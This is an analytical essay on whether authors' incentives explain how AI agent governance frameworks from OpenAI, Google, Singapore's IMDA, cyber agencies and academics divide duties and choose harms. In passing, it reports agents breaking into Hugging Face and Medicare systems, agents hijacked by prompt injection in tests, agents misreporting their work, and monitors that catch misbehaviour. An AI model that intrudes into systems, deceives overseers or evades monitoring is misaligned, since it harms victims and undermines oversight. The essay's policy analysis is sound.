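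METR drew a different lesson and called for independent investigations into the root causes of agent incidents. According to The Decoder, these should cover which safeguards were active, whether the agents colluded or tried to deceive people, and whether the developer's fixes address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months. METR's staff and their Redwood colleague spent six days at OpenAI, which suggests that current practice is far from a full investigation. OpenAI's own investigation process and planned fixes were outside their remit.

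The five main documents appear not to have changed in response to the incidents. The two company papers and the academic paper are finished works. IMDA last updated its framework on 5 June, before any of the incidents became public, and the Singapore government was still reviewing its frameworks in November. The Australian agency's two notices refer readers back to the May guidance without amending it. A comparison made at the end of 2026 should therefore list the notices and the companies' new rules as separate, dated entries, because the frameworks don't reflect the summer's incidents.

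### What publicised incidents leave out

Four incidents are too few to rank the frameworks, and they are not a fair sample. Three are break-ins by agents from two companies that investigated themselves and disclosed the results. A company that investigated less thoroughly, or didn't disclose what it found, would have fewer incidents on record. Wijk and colleagues were aware of this problem. They say that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting decisions, although they stand by the report's conclusions.

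The incidents were also easy to report, because an agent entered a system at a known time, logs recorded it and an identifiable victim could complain. Even so, OpenAI found the Medicare break-in only by reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. No log would show that hundreds of purchasing agents had gradually stopped buying from small suppliers, or that a user had come to depend on an assistant that flattered them. Harms like these, which Chan and colleagues and Google DeepMind's researchers stressed, could be common without making the news.

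None of the four incidents involved an outside attacker hijacking an agent, a danger that security agencies and companies write about at length. This doesn't show that hijacking is rare, since Microsoft's researchers repeatedly hijacked agents in tests. The ten-harm matrix, by contrast, has no row that clearly covers an agent that becomes the intruder, so coders should add one.

Better reporting would correct only part of the imbalance. Australia's proposed rule covers misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, so it would produce a much fuller record of break-ins but leave slow harms as hard to see as before. Judging the frameworks by the number of reported incidents would then make the security agencies look increasingly far-sighted, whether or not they were. To test the other warnings, a regulator would have to collect its own evidence, for example by comparing which suppliers win orders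 before and after firms in a region adopt the same agent.

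## What the authors' incentives explain, and what they do not

In OpenAI's 2023 white paper, Shavit and colleagues have the model developer lead on only one of the seven practices and make the system deployer responsible for most of the others. When OpenAI deploys its own agents, the deployer's duties fall on it too, so this division may not suit the company as well as its role as a model developer suggests.

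An incentive is a useful explanation only if it leads to a prediction that could turn out to be false. Otherwise, people can find a selfish motive after the fact for whatever a company does, such as wanting good publicity when it accepts a duty or wanting to save money when it declines one.

### Predictions that could fail

| Authors | Incentive | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
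| Companies | Avoid liability and sell agents | They pass duties to deployers and users, and pass on more as their agent business grows | They accept duties they could have passed on, or publish warnings that could hurt sales |
| Government agencies | Stay within their mandates | They cover the harms they have powers over and skip the rest | They cover harms outside their mandates |
| Governments that court investment | Encourage firms to adopt agents | Their guidance is more permissive than that of other governments | They advise firms against using popular agents |
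| Academics | Earn credit for new ideas without paying to carry them out | They invent categories and propose remedies that are hard to apply | They reuse other people's categories and try them on real agents |

Factors other than incentives could explain many of the same differences. People writing later can draw on more experience of agents, and those writing for engineers will leave out subjects that policymakers need. Authors also tend to write most about what they know best, and those who can see agents in use may notice failures that outsiders miss. Comparing two documents from the same organisation, or from the same month, helps to choose between these explanations, because whatever the documents have in common can't explain how they differ.

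### Whether companies pass duties on

OpenAI had more to gain from passing duties on in 2026 than in 2023. By the end of 2025 it offered ChatGPT Agent, which uses websites on the user's behalf; Codex, a coding agent; and AgentKit, which businesses use to build their own agents (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, 2026).

The prediction mostly fails. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 places duties on OpenAI alone. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI gave its staff a 30-minute limit for dealing with severe alerts. In its policy paper, OpenAI asks governments to require every party to secure the systems it controls, which would add duties for OpenAI as well as for deployers and users.

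The law changed between the two dates, though. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and companies that sign the EU's code of practice must supply one, so OpenAI may have accepted some of these duties because it had to. The comparison is better evidence about security. Shavit and colleagues proposed no practice against hijacking in 2023, but OpenAI has since written at length about attacks and containment, even though its commercial reasons to avoid the subject grew. The paper's early date therefore explains the gap better than self-interest does.

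Shavit and colleagues also warned that price competition could lead deployers to choose cheap monitors, and they admitted the limits of their own practices. A sales department would probably have cut both points. A sceptic could answer that the warning about prices helps to justify common rules, which would stop cheaper rivals from undercutting OpenAI. Nothing in the paper rules this out, but under the simpler hypothesis that companies protect their sales, we would expect the paper not to mention these problems.

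Two OpenAI products give the hypothesis more support. ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive steps such as paying, and OpenAI has published a safety report on it. In AgentKit, protections are mostly optional modules that the customer can add. OpenAI sold both in 2025, so neither the date nor a lack of expertise explains the difference. Staufer and colleagues also found that, across the industry, companies that sell agents to consumers usually build protections in, while companies that sell tools for building agents, such as Zapier and Salesforce, leave more of them to the customer.

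The division of duties may reflect who controls what rather than self-interest. A company that sells a tool for building agents can't foresee every agent its customers will make, and those customers can't inspect the model. If the software company built the purchasing agent with such a tool, the toolmaker could reasonably leave the spending cap to the software company. The toolmaker would have a weaker excuse for making protection against prompt injection optional, because nearly every agent that reads outside text needs it. Self-interest is the more plausible explanation when a company gives a duty to someone who is badly placed to carry it out.

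People also pass duties on when nobody could sue them. Lee and colleagues asked 35 IBM developers to each rank up to five risks to their own product and explain the order. The consequences they mentioned most often were effects on the quality of the agent's work (14 developers), user adoption (13), the severity of failures in use (12) and regulatory compliance (11). Fourteen also considered how robust the system already seemed. Fifteen described some risks as outside their responsibility, often because another team had built the component. Teams within a company don't normally sue one another, so the division of work explains this better than liability does.

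The same interviews give mixed evidence on whether developers were trying to save effort. Twenty-two developers said that safeguards raised engineering costs, and nine had put safeguards off because of time pressure. Yet some gave a risk higher priority when nobody understood how to reduce it, although an easier risk would have taken less work. All the developers worked for one company and already had experience with such risks, so they were probably more careful than average. They also build products rather than write frameworks. The study shows how commercial goals can narrow people's attention without anyone intending to hide a harm, but it doesn't show that this happened when OpenAI wrote its white paper.

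### What companies disclose and promise

A company worried about liability might publish little about safety. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents, using only public sources up to the end of 2025. Eight of the 45 concerned safety, and they found nothing for 135 of the resulting 240 entries. The missing share was largest for agents sold to businesses (66%) and smallest for chat assistants (44%). Developers published scores for the abilities of nine agents but disclosed no internal safety test results for 25.

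Those figures are consistent with a wish to sell, but the differences between companies don't fit a fear of lawsuits. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft have a lot to lose in court, yet published the most about safety. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information for all eight safety entries. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI and the agent company Manus had information for one each. Large developers have more staff to write reports and face more public scrutiny. They also run their own models, while a small software company that rents a model can report much less about it.

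An empty entry means that Staufer and colleagues found no public information, so the company may have run tests without publishing them. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four companies made substantive comments. The index is therefore good evidence of how open the companies are, but weak evidence of how safe their agents are.

Company promises are also vague, and one law may give companies a reason to keep them that way. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. If a company has promised only to "consider" pausing development, it would be hard to show that it broke that promise. Stelling and colleagues assessed 12 companies' frameworks and found such wording for many important decisions. They also often found no statement of who would make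 the final decision. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

Inexperience is the obvious alternative explanation, since nobody has decades of practice managing the risks of advanced AI. Stelling and colleagues' scores allow a rough test of this. For each criterion, they took the best score any of the 12 companies achieved, which shows what is already feasible.

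| Area | Best practice of any company | Median company | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as audits and oversight | 75% | 20% | 55 points |
| Reducing risks | 54% | 21% | 33 points |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% | 31 points |
| Analysing risks | 39% | 17% | 22 points |

Inexperience can explain why even the best practice in analysing risks scores only 39%. It does not explain weak governance well, because AI companies could copy the auditors and risk officers that other industries have had for decades. Seven of the 12 AI companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

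The remaining explanations include unwillingness and incomplete paperwork, since a company could have auditors without mentioning them in its framework. The scores also depend on the benchmark, which Stelling and colleagues took from a 2025 proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, was also one of the assessors. Companies therefore lost marks whenever they disagreed with the assessors' idea of good risk management.

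### Which harms companies choose to study

Google DeepMind's 2024 paper on assistants covers flattery, dependence and loneliness, while Google's 2025 security paper covers hijacked agents and leaked data. Both came from the same company about a year apart, so Google's general interest in selling agents can't by itself explain why they differ. Each team's task and intended readers explain the difference better.

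A third Google text from the same period is a speech that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave at the company's annual developer event on 14 May 2024, weeks after the paper on assistants came out. He said agents would plan ahead and work across software under the user's supervision, and his first example was shopping. Hendrix (2024), in *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants*, quotes this pitch and then interviews two of the paper's authors, Iason Gabriel and Shannon Vallor. As the difference in audience would predict, the pitch to customers was about convenience, while the paper for researchers discussed manipulation.

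A purely self-interested company would have had little reason to publish the paper. Gabriel told Hendrix that people who develop a technology know things about it before others do, and so have a responsibility to think through what might happen. This is a plausible motive, though publishing also required little of Google because the paper didn't bind any product team. Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, said that the commercial AI sector's incentives were misaligned with the outcomes people want, but that she couldn't speak for Google because she didn't work there. Treating the whole paper as the company's opinion would attribute her criticism to Google.

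Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test of employers' influence in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, and used an AI model to pick out the 1,178 about safety and reliability. They also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risks in actual use, such as medical advice and misinformation. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with such risks.

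Strauss and colleagues suggest three causes: commercial incentives, a belief that existential risks matter most, and outsiders' lack of access to data on how people use AI. The overall percentages can't distinguish between these causes, but the breakdown by topic helps. The table below shows each topic's share of the group's total output, with each paper credited to institutions in proportion to their share of its authors.

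| Topic | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, such as invented facts | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Effects on behaviour, such as persuasion and flattery | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |

Companies published about accuracy at twice the universities' rate, and about misinformation at roughly a third of the universities' rate. This fits the commercial hypothesis, because customers notice invented facts, while much of the harm from misinformation falls on people who aren't customers. It also matches the IBM developers' priorities. But companies are not simply avoiding safety, since 16% of their papers concerned safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'.

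The behaviour row is harder to explain by profit. Universities don't sell assistants, yet they studied persuasion and flattery as rarely as companies did. Researchers who can't see how people use an assistant over many months will struggle to study its effects on them. Companies can see this but published no more, so a lack of data can't fully explain their low figure, and the causes may differ between the two groups.

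The counts miss some relevant work. Strauss and colleagues report that none of the papers on behaviour covered addiction or relationships with AI, although the DeepMind paper appeared within their period and discusses emotional dependence at length. Their search probably missed it because they selected papers with terms such as "language model" in the title or abstract. Strauss and colleagues also have an incentive, since they work for the AI Disclosures Project and recommend that companies disclose more data. Their recommendation may still be right, but they deserve the same scrutiny as the companies.

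### Whether governments write for investors or within their mandates

Singapore's version 1.5 and the guidance from the six cyber agencies came out about three weeks apart, so their dates explain almost none of the difference between them. Both address organisations that adopt agents, though the agencies also address developers. The agencies recommend agents only for low-risk work, while Singapore's IMDA explains how firms can use them for more than that. According to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026), IMDA launched the text at a technology summit, with case studies involving Google, Tencent, Workday and PwC. The investment hypothesis predicts this pattern.

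One of the case studies counts against this explanation, since the advice on OpenClaw is to keep a popular agent away from critical systems, sensitive data and payments. The comparison between countries is also weaker than it looks. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes an American executive order against AI regulation by individual states and delays to Britain's AI bill, yet both countries' cyber agencies signed the strict guidance. Two months earlier, Britain's consumer, privacy, financial and communications regulators had begun a joint paper from the position that regulation should enable innovation. Governments issue these texts through several agencies, and which agency wrote a text seems to matter more than how much its country wants investment.

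An agency's mandate explains much of what it covers, as with Britain's privacy and consumer regulators, but it doesn't explain which agencies cover deception. The cyber agencies mainly defend against attackers, but they also wrote about agents that misreport their own work when no attacker is involved. IMDA left deception out, though its framework covers a wider range of harms. Professional training may be a better explanation, because security specialists already plan for insiders who lie and delete logs.

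More than 60 companies commented on Singapore's framework and may have bent it to their interests. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 sets of experts in early 2024 about how industry influenced AI policy, mainly in the United States. None of the experts worked for a company that developed general-purpose models. Agenda-setting, or influencing what policymakers discuss in the first place, came up in 15 of the interviews, advocacy in 13 and influence over academic research in 10. One interviewee worried about rules that would exempt model developers and burden deployers instead.

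Even so, most of the experts did not think industry had captured American policy. Wei and colleagues say that capture requires both industry influence and a resulting policy that harms the public interest. Singapore's revision meets the first condition, but the evidence for the second is thin. After the companies' feedback, IMDA added a section on multi-agent risks and a check on careless reviewers, so a firm following version 1.5 has more to do than one following the January text. Some of the commenting companies sell monitoring and identity tools and may gain from these changes, but the changes could still be good advice.

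The interviews record opinion as it stood at the start of 2024. Birhane and colleagues have since analysed 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters, and identified 249 examples of methods that can lead to capture. The companies' most common methods were shaping public debate and breaking laws or interpreting them in contentious ways. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how often capture happens, and news stories would be a poor sample for doing so.

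Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested the claim that companies win influence by flooding regulators with technical information. They analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of the same length, those from universities contained 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses, and universities cited about eight times as much research. Companies are therefore not overwhelming regulators with evidence in these comments, though they may be doing so elsewhere.

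Industry may still have had influence, since companies can also lobby officials, testify to Congress and give interviews. Trade associations, which usually represent companies, cited over three times as many legal sources as individual businesses did, so firms may be leaving the detailed argument to them. We also can't learn much about Singapore from the comments, because the process and the companies there were different.

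### Whether academics invent too much

Inventing categories is a poor way to identify academic self-interest, because almost everyone who writes about agents does it. Among academics, Chan and colleagues have four characteristics of agency, Feng and colleagues have five levels of autonomy, and Birhane and colleagues have 27 mechanisms of capture. Outside academia, Microsoft's engineers listed 27 ways for agents to fail and later added seven more, and the cyber agencies sorted risks into five classes.

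The AI Agent Index gives some evidence against the hypothesis. Staufer and colleagues chose not to add another definition of an agent and selected their 30 products using characteristics from earlier papers, including those of Chan and colleagues. The work was useful but unglamorous, and it took seven annotators and 1,350 entries. The index isn't entirely independent of the work it draws on, because its authors include Kevin Feng, who helped devise the levels of autonomy, and Noam Kolt, who wrote about agency law.

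Feng and colleagues, who devised the levels of autonomy, proposed certifying each agent at a single maximum level. When the levels were applied, however, most agents covered a range, and ChatGPT Agent ranged from 2 to 4. Certifying it at level 4 would tell a user little about how it handles a task at level 2. A single level would also tell a user little about the purchasing agent if it only compared quotes for machine parts but ordered boxes by itself. Academics can propose a certificate without paying to run the scheme, so the prediction about costs looks right in this case.

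Universities also promote their own research. Tran and colleagues found that 40% of the research works in university comments had an author from the same university, compared with 16% for businesses citing their own staff. But a large university employs thousands of researchers, and a law professor who cites a computer scientist on the same campus counts as citing their own institution. After adjusting for comment length and other factors, Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between any two groups in whether a comment contained any self-citation. Businesses cited themselves less often, but 64% of their self-citations were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38% for universities.

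### What a text can show about motive

A document can show which party its authors gave a duty to, whether they wrote "should" or "must", what they left out, what they changed between versions and whether they published something against their interests. It can't show why they made those choices, or which sentences a lawyer removed before publication. A missing topic is especially weak evidence of motive. IMDA's silence on deception could reflect its readers, its expertise or an oversight, and the text doesn't show which.

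Better evidence of motive comes from outside the finished document. Drafts would show when a duty disappeared, and explanations of changes would help show why. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time, but without such explanations they couldn't always tell whether a company was correcting a mistake or retreating from a promise. Tran and colleagues could match evidence to the organisation that supplied it because American agencies publish most comments and must usually release others on request. A similar study for Singapore would compare the 60 companies' submissions with the changes IMDA made.

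Someone comparing frameworks should therefore judge each claim on its own evidence, whatever its author's motive. For example, a regulator could check OpenAI's warning about cheap monitors by comparing how much misbehaviour the monitors of cheap and expensive agents catch.
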